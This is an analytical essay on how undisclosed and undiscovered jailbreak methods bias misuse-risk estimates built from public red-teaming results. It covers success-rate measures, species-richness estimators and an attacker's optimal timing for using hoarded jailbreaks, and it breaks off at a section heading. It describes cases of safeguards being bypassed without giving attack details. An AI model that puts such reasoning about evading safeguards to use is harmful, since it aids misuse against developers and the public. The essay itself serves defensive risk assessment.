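# How unpublished attack methods affect risk estimates built from public red-teaming results

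## Attacks, safeguards and the measures used in risk estimates

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it, either with its owner's consent or for research. Developers, governments and insurers use the published results to judge how easily someone could misuse the system. Those results include only attacks that somebody tried and was willing and free to describe. Criminals keep some working attacks secret, testers under contract don't disclose others, and some haven't been discovered yet. A risk estimate based on published results can therefore be wrong by an amount that is hard for outsiders to measure.

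In June 2026, the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model so capable at hacking that the company added new safeguards against that use. An unnamed outside partner sent the model requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and evading defences. It sent the requests both plainly and with 30 publicly known methods for getting round safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model complied with none of the requests. An analyst at an insurer or a ministry has to decide what that result implies about the chance of misuse.

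A score of zero for public methods does not rule out a working unpublished attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found one while testing the same launch version of the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report that accompanied the release, describes AISI's findings. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had an attack that drew answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model runs tools step by step, though it worked only some of the time and they were still improving it on release day. The two teams used different questions, and AISI warned against treating the hours it took as a measure of how strong the safeguards are. The 30 failures do make it unlikely that someone could copy a method from the web and have it work on the first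 message.

A claim that no known attack works always refers to one collection of attacks and one standard of success. The firm 0DIN, which pays researchers for attacks on AI models, ran its own catalogue against Fable 5 on launch day. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 entries worked, compared with 91 for Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall does not state what counted as working, and 0DIN sells a scanning product, so the 11 reported successes hardly refute a finding of zero.

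### Layers of protection, and who tests them

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on Anthropic's computers and users reach it over the internet. Anthropic can therefore use several safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. The model learns in training to refuse, and separate AI systems called classifiers inspect the traffic. A probe reads the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block. After a block, the user usually gets an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

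*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two further safeguards. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to open new accounts, and the developer retrains its classifiers daily on newly discovered attacks. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, loses most of these protections. The user can remove the refusals and switch off the classifiers, and the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's machine.

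A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the technique must be automatic or trivial to apply and the answers must match what an unprotected model would give. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because serious misuse tends to take many requests, and a universal method means the attacker doesn't have to start over for each one.

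The least serious jailbreaks give access to almost nothing. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes a jailbreak as "minor" if it unlocks only requests within this margin. A simple count of jailbreaks does not separate these from more serious ones.

Testers differ in what they may publish. Developers use their own staff and, increasingly, automated attackers. Government institutes such as AISI test models before release and pass their findings to the developer. Anthropic also hired specialist firms to test Fable 5. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting a single attack to the launch safeguards before it could exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Bounty programmes pay outsiders who submit working attacks. Academics and hobbyists mostly publish what they find, and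 they supply a large part of the public methods, meaning attacks described openly enough for others to reproduce.

### What the published measures count

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack obtains the prohibited output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this rate depends on which harmful requests are chosen, who or what judges the answers, the conditions under which the attacker works, and how repeated tries are combined. The last choice alone can change the rate greatly. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, an attacker with 100 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

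Attack success rates also depend on whether the attack is static (fixed in advance) or adaptive (revised in response to the particular defence). Anthropic ran an automated attacker that could use up to 400 turns with Fable 5, break a job into harmless-looking pieces and rewind the conversation after a block. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic thinks the 5% reflects simple tasks that have legitimate as well as harmful uses. That may be right, but Fable 5 now has published success rates of both 0% and 5%, each correct for the attacker used.

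Time to jailbreak is the number of hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak that meets a stated standard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak because the tester found and applied a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both figures measure the time to find a working attack, so someone who already has one needs only the time to run it, which may be minutes on either system.

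Bounty results count valid submissions under a programme's rules by a certain date, so they exclude attacks that people found but chose not to submit. By June 5, 2026, the public bounty that Anthropic ran with the security firm Gray Swan had drawn about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and had produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they could not automate heavily or rewind a conversation after a block. A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 itself had 2,000 submissions and no successes.

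Classifier recall is the share of harmful exchanges that a classifier flags. On a benchmark that asks models to write exploits, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%), after 27 turns on average. These were ordinary benchmark attempts that nobody had tried to disguise. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports recall against a known attack. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Recall is measured on a particular set of examples, which cannot include a method the developer has never seen.

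None of the four measures covers what happens after the model answers. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since a compliant answer can be wrong or useless to a novice.

### Attacker's cost and misuse loss

People use "the cost of misuse" for two different quantities. The attacker's cost is the least money, time and skill needed to get a working bypass. The misuse loss is the harm that misuse causes to others, usually stated as an expected amount per year. When the attacker's cost falls, the misuse loss tends to rise.

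Missing methods can also make the estimate of attacker effort too high and the estimate of misuse loss too low. Attacker effort is the minimum over all the methods an attacker could use, and the minimum over the public methods alone can't be lower than that. Suppose the fastest public method takes 40 hours of skilled work, but someone is privately selling one that takes two. An analyst who sees only the public methods will use the 40-hour figure. Since fewer people will spend 40 hours than two, the analyst will expect too few successful attempts and underestimate misuse loss.

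The size of the error depends on which methods are missing. An unpublished method that takes more effort than the best public one causes no error. An easier method held by a single group reduces the effort only for that group, until the group sells it or loses control of it. Missing methods make the estimated loss too low only if everything else is equal. An analyst who overestimates how much the model adds to an attack can still overestimate the loss.

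### Four groups of non-public methods

Three of the four groups contain undisclosed methods, which are working attacks that somebody knows but has not made public. The fourth contains unfound methods, which are attacks that would work but that nobody has discovered.

Attack methods held by criminals or states affect present risk most directly, because the holders can use them today and the developer has no reason to prepare a fix until some use is discovered. These methods may leave few traces. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that a patient attacker may save a strong jailbreak for a more capable model, in which case a year with few known attacks is weak evidence of safety. Where such methods are for sale, developers can partly address the problem by buying them. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on black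 markets once the price drops to what a lone amateur might pay.

Once a developer fixes an attack method reported in confidence, that method adds little to the present risk from the model. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found nearly fits this description. Such methods are still worth knowing about, because each one gives some indication of how many others may exist, and because a fix to one company's model doesn't protect another's. A fix for the reported technique also may not stop a reworked version.

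When a developer has received a report of an attack but has not yet fixed the problem, the attack still works, though few people can use it. AISI's attack on Fable 5 was in roughly this position on release day. The danger is that the method leaks or someone else finds it independently, but the developer at least knows what to look for in its logs. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published in mid-2026 accounts for this limited access by rating a jailbreak partly on how easily an attacker could obtain it. A method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on that measure, the same as one that takes months of specialist work to find. That score is reasonable as long as the method stays secret.

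Attack methods that no one has found do no harm today. The risk they add depends on how quickly people will find them. That rate probably rises after release, when many more people start looking. There is little doubt that such methods exist. AISI wrote in its trends report that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

In the September 2026 *System Card* for the successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the top band of Anthropic's scale. The statement could be true even if Anthropic knows about less severe jailbreaks, or if there are jailbreaks of any severity that a criminal holds or that nobody has found.

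### From attack result to misuse loss

An attack result becomes a risk estimate through a chain of four links: how many actors try, how likely they are to get a working bypass, how much the model then adds to what they could do anyway (the uplift), and how much harm a success causes. Clymer and colleagues write the expected yearly loss as

loss = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The model's contribution is the difference between the loss with the safeguarded model on the market and the loss with no model at all.

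Safeguards enter as a delay. Let *Q* be the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day, so that *r* requests take *r/Q* days on an unprotected model, and let *E(r)* be the extra time spent evading safeguards. Then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests and makes five a day, which takes 20 days. If evasion adds 40 days, the attacker reaches that chance of success on day 60, and anyone who would give up after a month never reaches it. With an undisclosed method that cuts the evasion time to one day, the same attacker reaches it on day 21.

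**Undisclosed methods affect the second link, the chance of a working bypass**, which is *E(r)* in the model. They may also affect the first, the number of attempts, because an easy bypass could attract people who would otherwise not have tried. Clymer and colleagues hold that number fixed. Undisclosed methods don't change the uplift or the harm per success, and if either is small, a bypass can add very little to the misuse loss. For example, the Amazon technique got Fable 5 to produce one working demonstration of an exploit, but Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. On that evidence, the bypass added almost nothing to the misuse loss.

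The model is a poor fit for secret methods for two reasons. First, it describes novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, whereas the groups most likely to stockpile jailbreaks have far more of both. Second, it relies on the developer noticing problems. In a simulation with example settings, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the danger threshold after a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. Their simulated developer promises to respond within one month of learning of the problem. This leaves ample time if the developer learns of the jailbreak immediately, but if the method is undisclosed, most of the three months may pass before the developer finds out.

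## What known attacks reveal about those not yet found

The cheapest known attack on a system is an upper bound on the attacker's cost. Write *K* for the set of known methods, *A* for all the methods that would work, and *c(m)* for what method *m* costs in money, time and skill. If every method in *K* still works, then *K* is part of *A*, and

min of c(m) over A ≤ min of c(m) over K

An analyst with only public results knows that the estimate of how long an attack takes is, if anything, too high, but not by how much. If the best public method takes 40 hours, a private one might take 39 hours or ten minutes.

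The same logic applies to success rates if testers combine them request by request. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommended this for image classifiers, systems that label pictures and that an attacker fools by altering a picture very slightly. Let *f(a(x))* be 1 if the classifier still labels picture *x* correctly after attack *a*, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case accuracy is

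mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ]

For a language model, let *s(a, x)* be 1 if attack *a* obtains the prohibited answer to request *x*, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case attack success rate is then

mean over x of [ max over a of s(a, x) ]

Adding an attack to the collection can never lower the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. The figure usually reported is the average success rate of the single best attack, which is based on an attacker who uses the same method for every request. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on a software library for testing classifiers, describes an extreme case in which each attack fools the classifier on just one picture, a different one for each attack. With 100 such attacks and 100 pictures, each attack has a success rate of 1%, but the collection's rate is 100% because every picture has an attack that works on it.

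*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, notes that the best single attack often does almost as well as choosing the most effective attack for each picture. The gap is wider for the small open-weight language models in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), which reports tests using 100 harmful requests. One attack uses a second model to rewrite the request over several rounds. Its three versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests to Mistral-7B, and at least one of them succeeded on 88%. Another attack encodes the request. Its best setting succeeded on 17% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and at least one of its 36 settings succeeded on 43%.

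Some of that increase comes from trying more often. If the three versions had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on 93% of requests. The same calculation gives at least 62% for the 36 settings, whose success rates averaged 2.7%. Both observed figures are lower, so they don't show that different settings break different kinds of request. But an attacker can also make the extra tries, so the success rate of the best single setting understates what an attacker can achieve.

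### When the bound fails

The known attack that takes the least effort puts an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs only if it still works. Most of the entries in 0DIN's catalogue that worked against Opus 4.7 failed against Fable 5, so someone who assumed that the least demanding of them still worked could easily underestimate the effort needed. This is one way the public record overstates risk. The bound also applies only to the same kind of attacker, since a novice may need longer than the seven hours an expert spent.

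Testers also have to judge success correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues trace many unsupported conclusions about AI safety to measurements of low validity, and taking the best result per request makes this problem worse. Suppose an automated judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as successes, and its errors are independent. Over 36 settings, it would report at least one success on 52% of requests even if no attack worked.

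When both conditions hold, the revisions can be large. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on the same flaw, which made standard attacks fail without making the classifier robust. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One defence had 80% accuracy against the attack its developers used, but only 30% against the new one. The original result was correct for the original attack, but it gave no indication of how much lower the accuracy would be against the new one.

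### Estimating what remains from repeated finds

To judge the size of the error, an analyst needs some idea of how much remains to be found. How often testers rediscover the same methods helps with this. If they keep reporting the same few, they have probably seen most of what their way of searching can turn up, but if nearly every report describes something new, they haven't.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is *f₁/n*, where *n* is the number of observations and *f₁* is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Alan Turing worked it out while breaking the Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the estimate, but Good forgot the details and they are now lost.

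Suppose a developer has received 40 jailbreak reports that cover 22 methods. Fourteen methods appear once, five appear twice, and the other three account for the remaining 16 reports. The chance that the next report describes a new method is then about 14/40, or 35%. This estimate comes from treating each report in turn as if it were the next one and checking whether the other 39 already contain its method, which they don't in 14 of the 40 cases.

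Forty reports are very few for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz on how far the estimate can stray, whatever the underlying distribution. At 95% confidence, the margin is

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n)

For 40 reports, the guaranteed margin is 83 percentage points either way, too wide to rule anything out. Narrowing it to ten points would take about 2,600 reports. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the typical error is smaller. But *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), a study of how much language models know beyond what tests elicit, describes the estimator's variance as extremely high.

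A second estimator, Chao1, gives the number of kinds. Ecologists use it to work out how many species a survey missed. Chao, Colwell and colleagues (2009), in *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators*, give it as

S = S_obs + f₁² / (2f₂)

where *S_obs* is the number of kinds observed and *f₂* the number seen exactly twice. For the 40 reports this is 22 + 14²/(2 × 5) = 41.6 methods, so the developer has seen only about half. (A correction for sample size brings it down to 41.1.) The result is a lower estimate, whatever the mix of common and rare methods. There could be hundreds more, each so rare that the reports contain no trace of it.

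Chao and colleagues also derive formulas for how much more sampling would be needed. By these, the developer would need about 87 more reports to see 90% of the estimated total and about 310 more to see all of it. Both figures are minimums because the estimated total is itself a minimum. In the seven biological surveys they reanalysed, finding every estimated species would have required additional sampling equal to 1 to 11 times the original effort.

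*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) traces Chao's formula to work on animals that biologists catch, mark and release. The simplest version of that technique, capture–recapture, needs only two independent searches. Suppose one red team finds 12 methods, another finds 10, and four are common to both. The second team found a third of the first team's methods. If it also found a third of all methods, the total is 30. The teams found 18 between them, which would leave 12 that both missed. Chapman's standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimated total to 27.6.

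None of these estimates covers cost. If the missing methods had the same spread of costs as the known ones, there would be a 47% chance (19.6/41.6) that the cheapest method was among the missing ones. That assumption is doubtful, because methods that testers seldom find are probably harder to find and so cost more for an attacker starting from nothing. But a method that was hard to find may be easy to run, and an attacker who buys or copies it pays only any purchase price and the cost of running it.

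### When testers find nothing

When testing produces no successes, there are no repeats to count, but the number of hours tested still limits how often successes are likely to occur. If successes arrive at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e^(−λT)*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *λ* = 3.0/*T*. After 3,000 hours without a success, the 95% upper limit is about one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers working a total of 10,000 hours could still find about ten.

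The true rate may be well below that limit and still matter. At one success per 10,000 hours, a 3,000-hour test would find nothing 74% of the time, but attackers spending 10,000 hours would have a 63% chance of at least one success, which may be enough if the finder shares it.

Anthropic's public bounty produced no universal jailbreak in roughly 1,000 hours of work, which gives an upper limit of about three per 1,000 hours for people working under the programme's rules. All 30 public methods tried against Fable 5 failed, which gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the success rate of further methods from the same pool. Neither limit applies to AISI's testers, who were not restricted to that pool or bound by the bounty's rules, and who got a first attack working within hours.

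Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does similar arithmetic for individual prompts. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, 299 trials are enough to bring the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%. A rate of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 trials. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to test for the 1% rate but almost useless for the lower one.

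*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that failing to identify risks does not mean they are low. Kaur accepts this criticism for rare harms but rejects it for common ones. An evaluator might use 520 prompts to decide whether a model's harm rate is a suspected value or half that value. If the suspected value is 1%, finding no harmful answers provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding exactly one. If it is one in 10,000, finding exactly one provides about 26 times as much evidence as finding none.

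Skilled testing can provide far more evidence than a large number of prompts. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one. A single failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts on a harm that occurs once in 1,000. If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against both systems, its failure gives no evidence about which kind it faced. These percentages are illustrative. To measure the real ones, a developer would have to try the same team on systems already known to be weak or strong, and published red-teaming results rarely include such a comparison.

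### Which way the estimates err

Capture–recapture assumes that the two teams search independently. Red teams usually read the same papers and start from the same public methods, so their finds will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low. If the overlap in the example were seven methods instead of four, the estimated total would fall from 30 to 17. Differences in how hard the methods are to find also lower the estimate, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

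The opposite error occurs if the teams divide up the work, because their findings overlap less. An overlap of two would double the estimate to 60. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives an example from mathematical writing, where authors cite a result either by its label or by its name. A search for labels and a search for names therefore overlap very little, so the estimated number of citations is too high. A developer that assigns each red team a different kind of attack would inflate its estimate in the same way.

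An estimate distorted in this way can look sound. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from several incomplete logs, then compared the estimates with the true count. In a live test, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs that passed integrity checks. Theodoro then simulated logs that were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the remaining record couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider. Two red teams that are both unable to find the same type of attack would likewise produce a wrong estimate that looks precise.

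Good–Turing has a different weakness: it predicts the next report from the same source. Criminals have different aims from bounty participants, who look for whatever the bounty rewards, so a method that participants find once in 1,000 tries might be one of the first a specialist attempts. In that case, the 35% in the example is too low an estimate of the specialist's chance of finding something new. Someone who deliberately withholds a method also keeps it out of the count, however often they use it.

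The estimates also depend on what counts as one method, which is largely a matter of taste. Suppose a second analyst decides that six of the 14 methods that appear once are really three pairs of rewordings. There are now 19 methods, of which eight appear once and eight appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 35% to 20%, and Chao1 falls from 41.6 methods to 23. The estimated number of missing methods drops from about 20 to four, although the reports are the same. An analyst can therefore underestimate the unseen part by merging methods too freely or overestimate it by splitting them too finely.

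Most public catalogues are unusable for this purpose because they list each method once. For a list of 22 methods with one entry each, Good–Turing gives a 100% chance that the next attack uses an unlisted method, because every listed method appears exactly once. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) make this point about software bugs in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. Their calculation requires the number of users who ran into each bug, which an ordinary bug list doesn't record. They describe the estimate as a conservative upper bound, but this is true only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples.

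After a fix, the old reports describe a system that no longer exists. If the fix removes an underlying weakness, it will also disable some methods that nobody has found yet, and the old estimate of what remains will be too high. If the fix introduces a new flaw, or the developer releases a new model, the old estimate may be too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that bugs hidden behind another bug don't undermine their bound, since only users who would have met the first bug can reach them. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker whose method stops working will look for another.

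### Experience from software testing

These methods have been tested most thoroughly in fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and each path through the software as a species. In one trial, on an image-handling library, the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had turned up exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours, with 124.8 million inputs and 95 paths that had turned up exactly once, the chance was less than one in a million.

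The same number is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash, since a crash nobody has seen would count as a new species. After a week, the fuzzer had found no crashes and an estimated 99.7% of the paths it could reach. Böhme adds in a footnote that all such claims hold only for inputs this fuzzer can generate. An equivalent restriction on a red team's estimate would exclude most of what an insurer wants to know, which is what other people could find with other techniques.

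Many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and vary them, so the chance of hitting a particular bug rises during the campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in this case. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. Human attackers also learn from earlier attempts, as AISI's testers did when they extended their attack on Fable 5 to longer tasks, so a success rate from the first few hours of testing can be too low.

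The error can also go the other way when discoveries arrive in clumps. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which 99 runs of a program have left four pieces of code visited exactly once. The 100th run enters a neglected part of the program and raises the number to 1,021. Good–Turing gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that visited at least one of these pieces, which gives 3/100. On real programs, the median error of their estimator was a fifth of Good–Turing's. Jailbreak reports can also clump, as when one paper describes a dozen variants, so it makes sense to count papers rather than variants.

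Estimates of the total number of kinds have been less accurate. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that earlier evaluations found these estimates systematically too low. The team has registered an experiment to test a proposed rule that the estimate should be trusted only once the number of items seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The developer in the example is far from that point, with 14 kinds seen once and five seen twice.

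### Use on AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these statistics to AI, mostly outside red-teaming. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good–Turing to estimate how often a deployed machine-learning system will meet situations it has too little data for. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) uses Chao1 to check whether a set of software flaw categories is complete. Theodoro cites a study that used capture–recapture to estimate how complete an LLM security audit was, treating each audit method as a separate capture. Nobody seems to have published a Good–Turing, Chao1 or capture–recapture estimate for jailbreak reports.

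The closest that red-teaming comes to estimating the effect of undiscovered attacks is a technique from medical statistics. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) describes tests in which an attacker tries one strategy after another on each harmful scenario. The paper uses the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the share of scenarios that remain unbroken after each number of strategies. Medical researchers use this method to account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Similarly, a scenario that withstands every strategy counts as unbroken so far, without being assumed unbreakable. This is the right way to treat a test that stopped early, but the curve ends at the last strategy tried, so it doesn't estimate how many more scenarios untried strategies would break.

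Lack of suitable data is probably the main reason for the gap. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) observes that catalogues of language-model failures give the final number of categories but not how that number grew as people examined more failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores its automated attacker on six measures, including how many distinct vulnerabilities it finds per unit of time and how different they are from known attacks, but none of the six is how often it finds the same vulnerability again. Bounty programmes are more likely to have that information, because they need to recognise duplicates to avoid paying twice for the same method. If a programme published the number of independent submissions for each method, outsiders could calculate *f₁/n*.

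## Why attackers may hold methods back

Risk estimates based on reported methods leave out jailbreaks that attackers keep secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a reason some attackers might save one. Using a jailbreak gives the developer a chance to notice and block it. An attacker who waits could use it on a stronger model that does more valuable work, but by then the developer may have closed the gap, or someone else may have found and reported the method.

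The essay presents this trade-off as a short calculation. Its argument is based on incentives, and it doesn't describe an actual stockpile of unpublished methods, though its author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups have one.

### The best time to use a jailbreak

Let *Δ* be the number of months the attacker waits. The essay assumes that a jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, so the chance that it still works after the wait is 2^(−Δ/h). It also assumes that the jailbreak gains one unit of value each time model capability doubles, which happens every *τ* months. A jailbreak that would bring in $100 today brings in $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is then

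U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

*h*/ln 2 is the jailbreak's mean life, so the best delay is the mean life minus one doubling time, *τ*. The essay sets *τ* at 4.3 months, which the research organisation METR measured as the current doubling time for the length of task that AI systems can complete. If the half-life is 12 months, the mean life is 17.3 months and the best delay is about 13. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working and is worth four times as much, so its expected value is 1.9 times that of immediate use. Waiting increases the expected value only if the half-life is longer than about three months. If it is two months, for example, the mean life is shorter than the doubling time and the attacker should act at once.

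Fairly small drawbacks to waiting can make the delay much shorter than 13 months. Waiting six months already raises the expected value to 1.7 times that of immediate use, so the attacker gets more than three-quarters of the gain from waiting the full 13 months.

### What lengthens or shortens the wait

The assumption about value matters most. Suppose value doubles along with capability instead of rising by one unit each time. Then

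U(Δ) = 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h)

If *h* is greater than *τ*, the expected value keeps growing as the attacker waits, so there is no finite best delay. With a half-life of 12 months, each further year of waiting multiplies the expected value by about 3.5. If *h* is less than *τ*, the attacker does best to act immediately. No real attacker waits forever, so the growth must eventually stop, most likely when a model can do the whole job and extra capability adds little. After that, waiting only reduces the expected value.

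This also means attackers don't always use a method immediately, even when its half-life is short. If no current model can carry out an attacker's plan, the attacker gains nothing by using a jailbreak today and will wait for a model that can, even if the jailbreak will probably have stopped working by then. The essay also discusses skilled groups that have not started looking for jailbreaks because models are still too weak for their purposes.

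Impatience shortens the wait. If the attacker discounts future gains at a rate *ρ* per month, the best delay becomes

Δ* = max(0, 1/(ln 2/h + ρ) − τ)

A criminal who values money a year from now at half its present worth would wait a little over four months instead of 13. A state agency with a secure budget might hardly discount the future at all, so the formula predicts that states will hoard more than people who need the income. Slower progress in AI also shortens the wait. If capability took 12 months to double, the patient attacker's wait would fall from 13 months to about five.

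Rivals who might find the same method add to the risk in the same way. Suppose each rival alone has a 50% chance of finding and exposing the method within 24 months. With two such rivals, the 13-month wait falls to about four months, and with six it almost disappears. This counts only rivals who would report the method or use it carelessly, because a rival who also keeps it secret doesn't harm the first holder. But if two groups know they hold the same jailbreak, and the first use will make it useless to both, each has a reason to use it just before the other, which could reduce the wait to zero.

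Quiet use removes much of the reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled when a nation should use a stockpiled software exploit. They separate persistence (*P*), the chance that an exploit survives if the holder leaves it alone, from stealth (*S*), the chance that it survives being used. SiliconANGLE (2014) reproduced their equation for the exploit's value *V*:

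V = Pr(s ≥ T) [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] wPV

Here *s* is what the holder stands to gain at the moment, *T* is the level at which the holder decides to act, *G(T)* is the average gain from acting, and *w* is a discount factor. Acting now is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*, so the holder should act when

s > w(P − S)V

If using a method doesn't make discovery more likely, *P* equals *S* and the holder does best to use the method at every opportunity. An attacker holding the jailbreak with a 12-month half-life could use it once now and, if it survives, again in 13 months. This is better than saving it as long as the early use leaves it at least 47% as likely to survive as it would be if unused.

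An analyst should distinguish quietly using an unpublished method from hoarding it, although neither appears in the public record. A hoarded method does no harm until its holder uses it, but quiet use already adds to the misuse loss.

The essay counts failure to transfer to new models as one of the ways a jailbreak can lose its value, but it treats both that risk and the growth in capability as continuous. In practice, both are concentrated at model releases. Suppose a stronger model comes out every four months. Waiting for the next one is worthwhile only if the jailbreak has more than a 52% chance of working on it. If the chance is 70% per release, the best plan is to wait for two releases, or eight months. Between releases, waiting adds risk and no benefit, so hoarded methods are most likely to appear soon after a more capable model does. A risk estimate made just before a launch would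 then be based on a record with unusually few recent methods.

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for jailbreaks, and they are hard to measure even for software exploits. Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* proposes a different model partly because Axelrod and Iliev's has more of these hard-to-measure quantities. The calculation is useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, but I would not read the 13 months as a forecast.

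### Attackers who have no need for anything new

Sophisticated attacks may also be rare because attackers haven't developed them. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) studies mass attackers, who go after many mostly low-value targets. Building a new exploit has a large upfront cost, while an old one stays profitable as long as enough victims haven't installed the fix. A mass attacker therefore puts off building the next exploit until income from the current one has fallen.

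The model predicts that mass attackers will exploit only one vulnerability per software version, mostly choose ones that are simple to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and his co-authors found support for these predictions in two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec. Earlier research they cite found that real attacks on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases.

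*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts in ordinary use were not significantly more complex than normal conversations, even in communities that specialise in jailbreaking, and that their complexity stayed stable over time. According to the paper, this suggests that human ingenuity limits how far attacks can develop. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if attackers were saving their best methods or were content with old ones.

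The risk estimate depends on which explanation is right. A group that has stockpiled methods can attack on the day a better AI model comes out, whereas a group that has put off the work still has to do it, and the developer may improve the safeguards in the meantime. The work-averse model also leaves out the specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets, and those groups are the most likely to stockpile.

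### How long software exploits last

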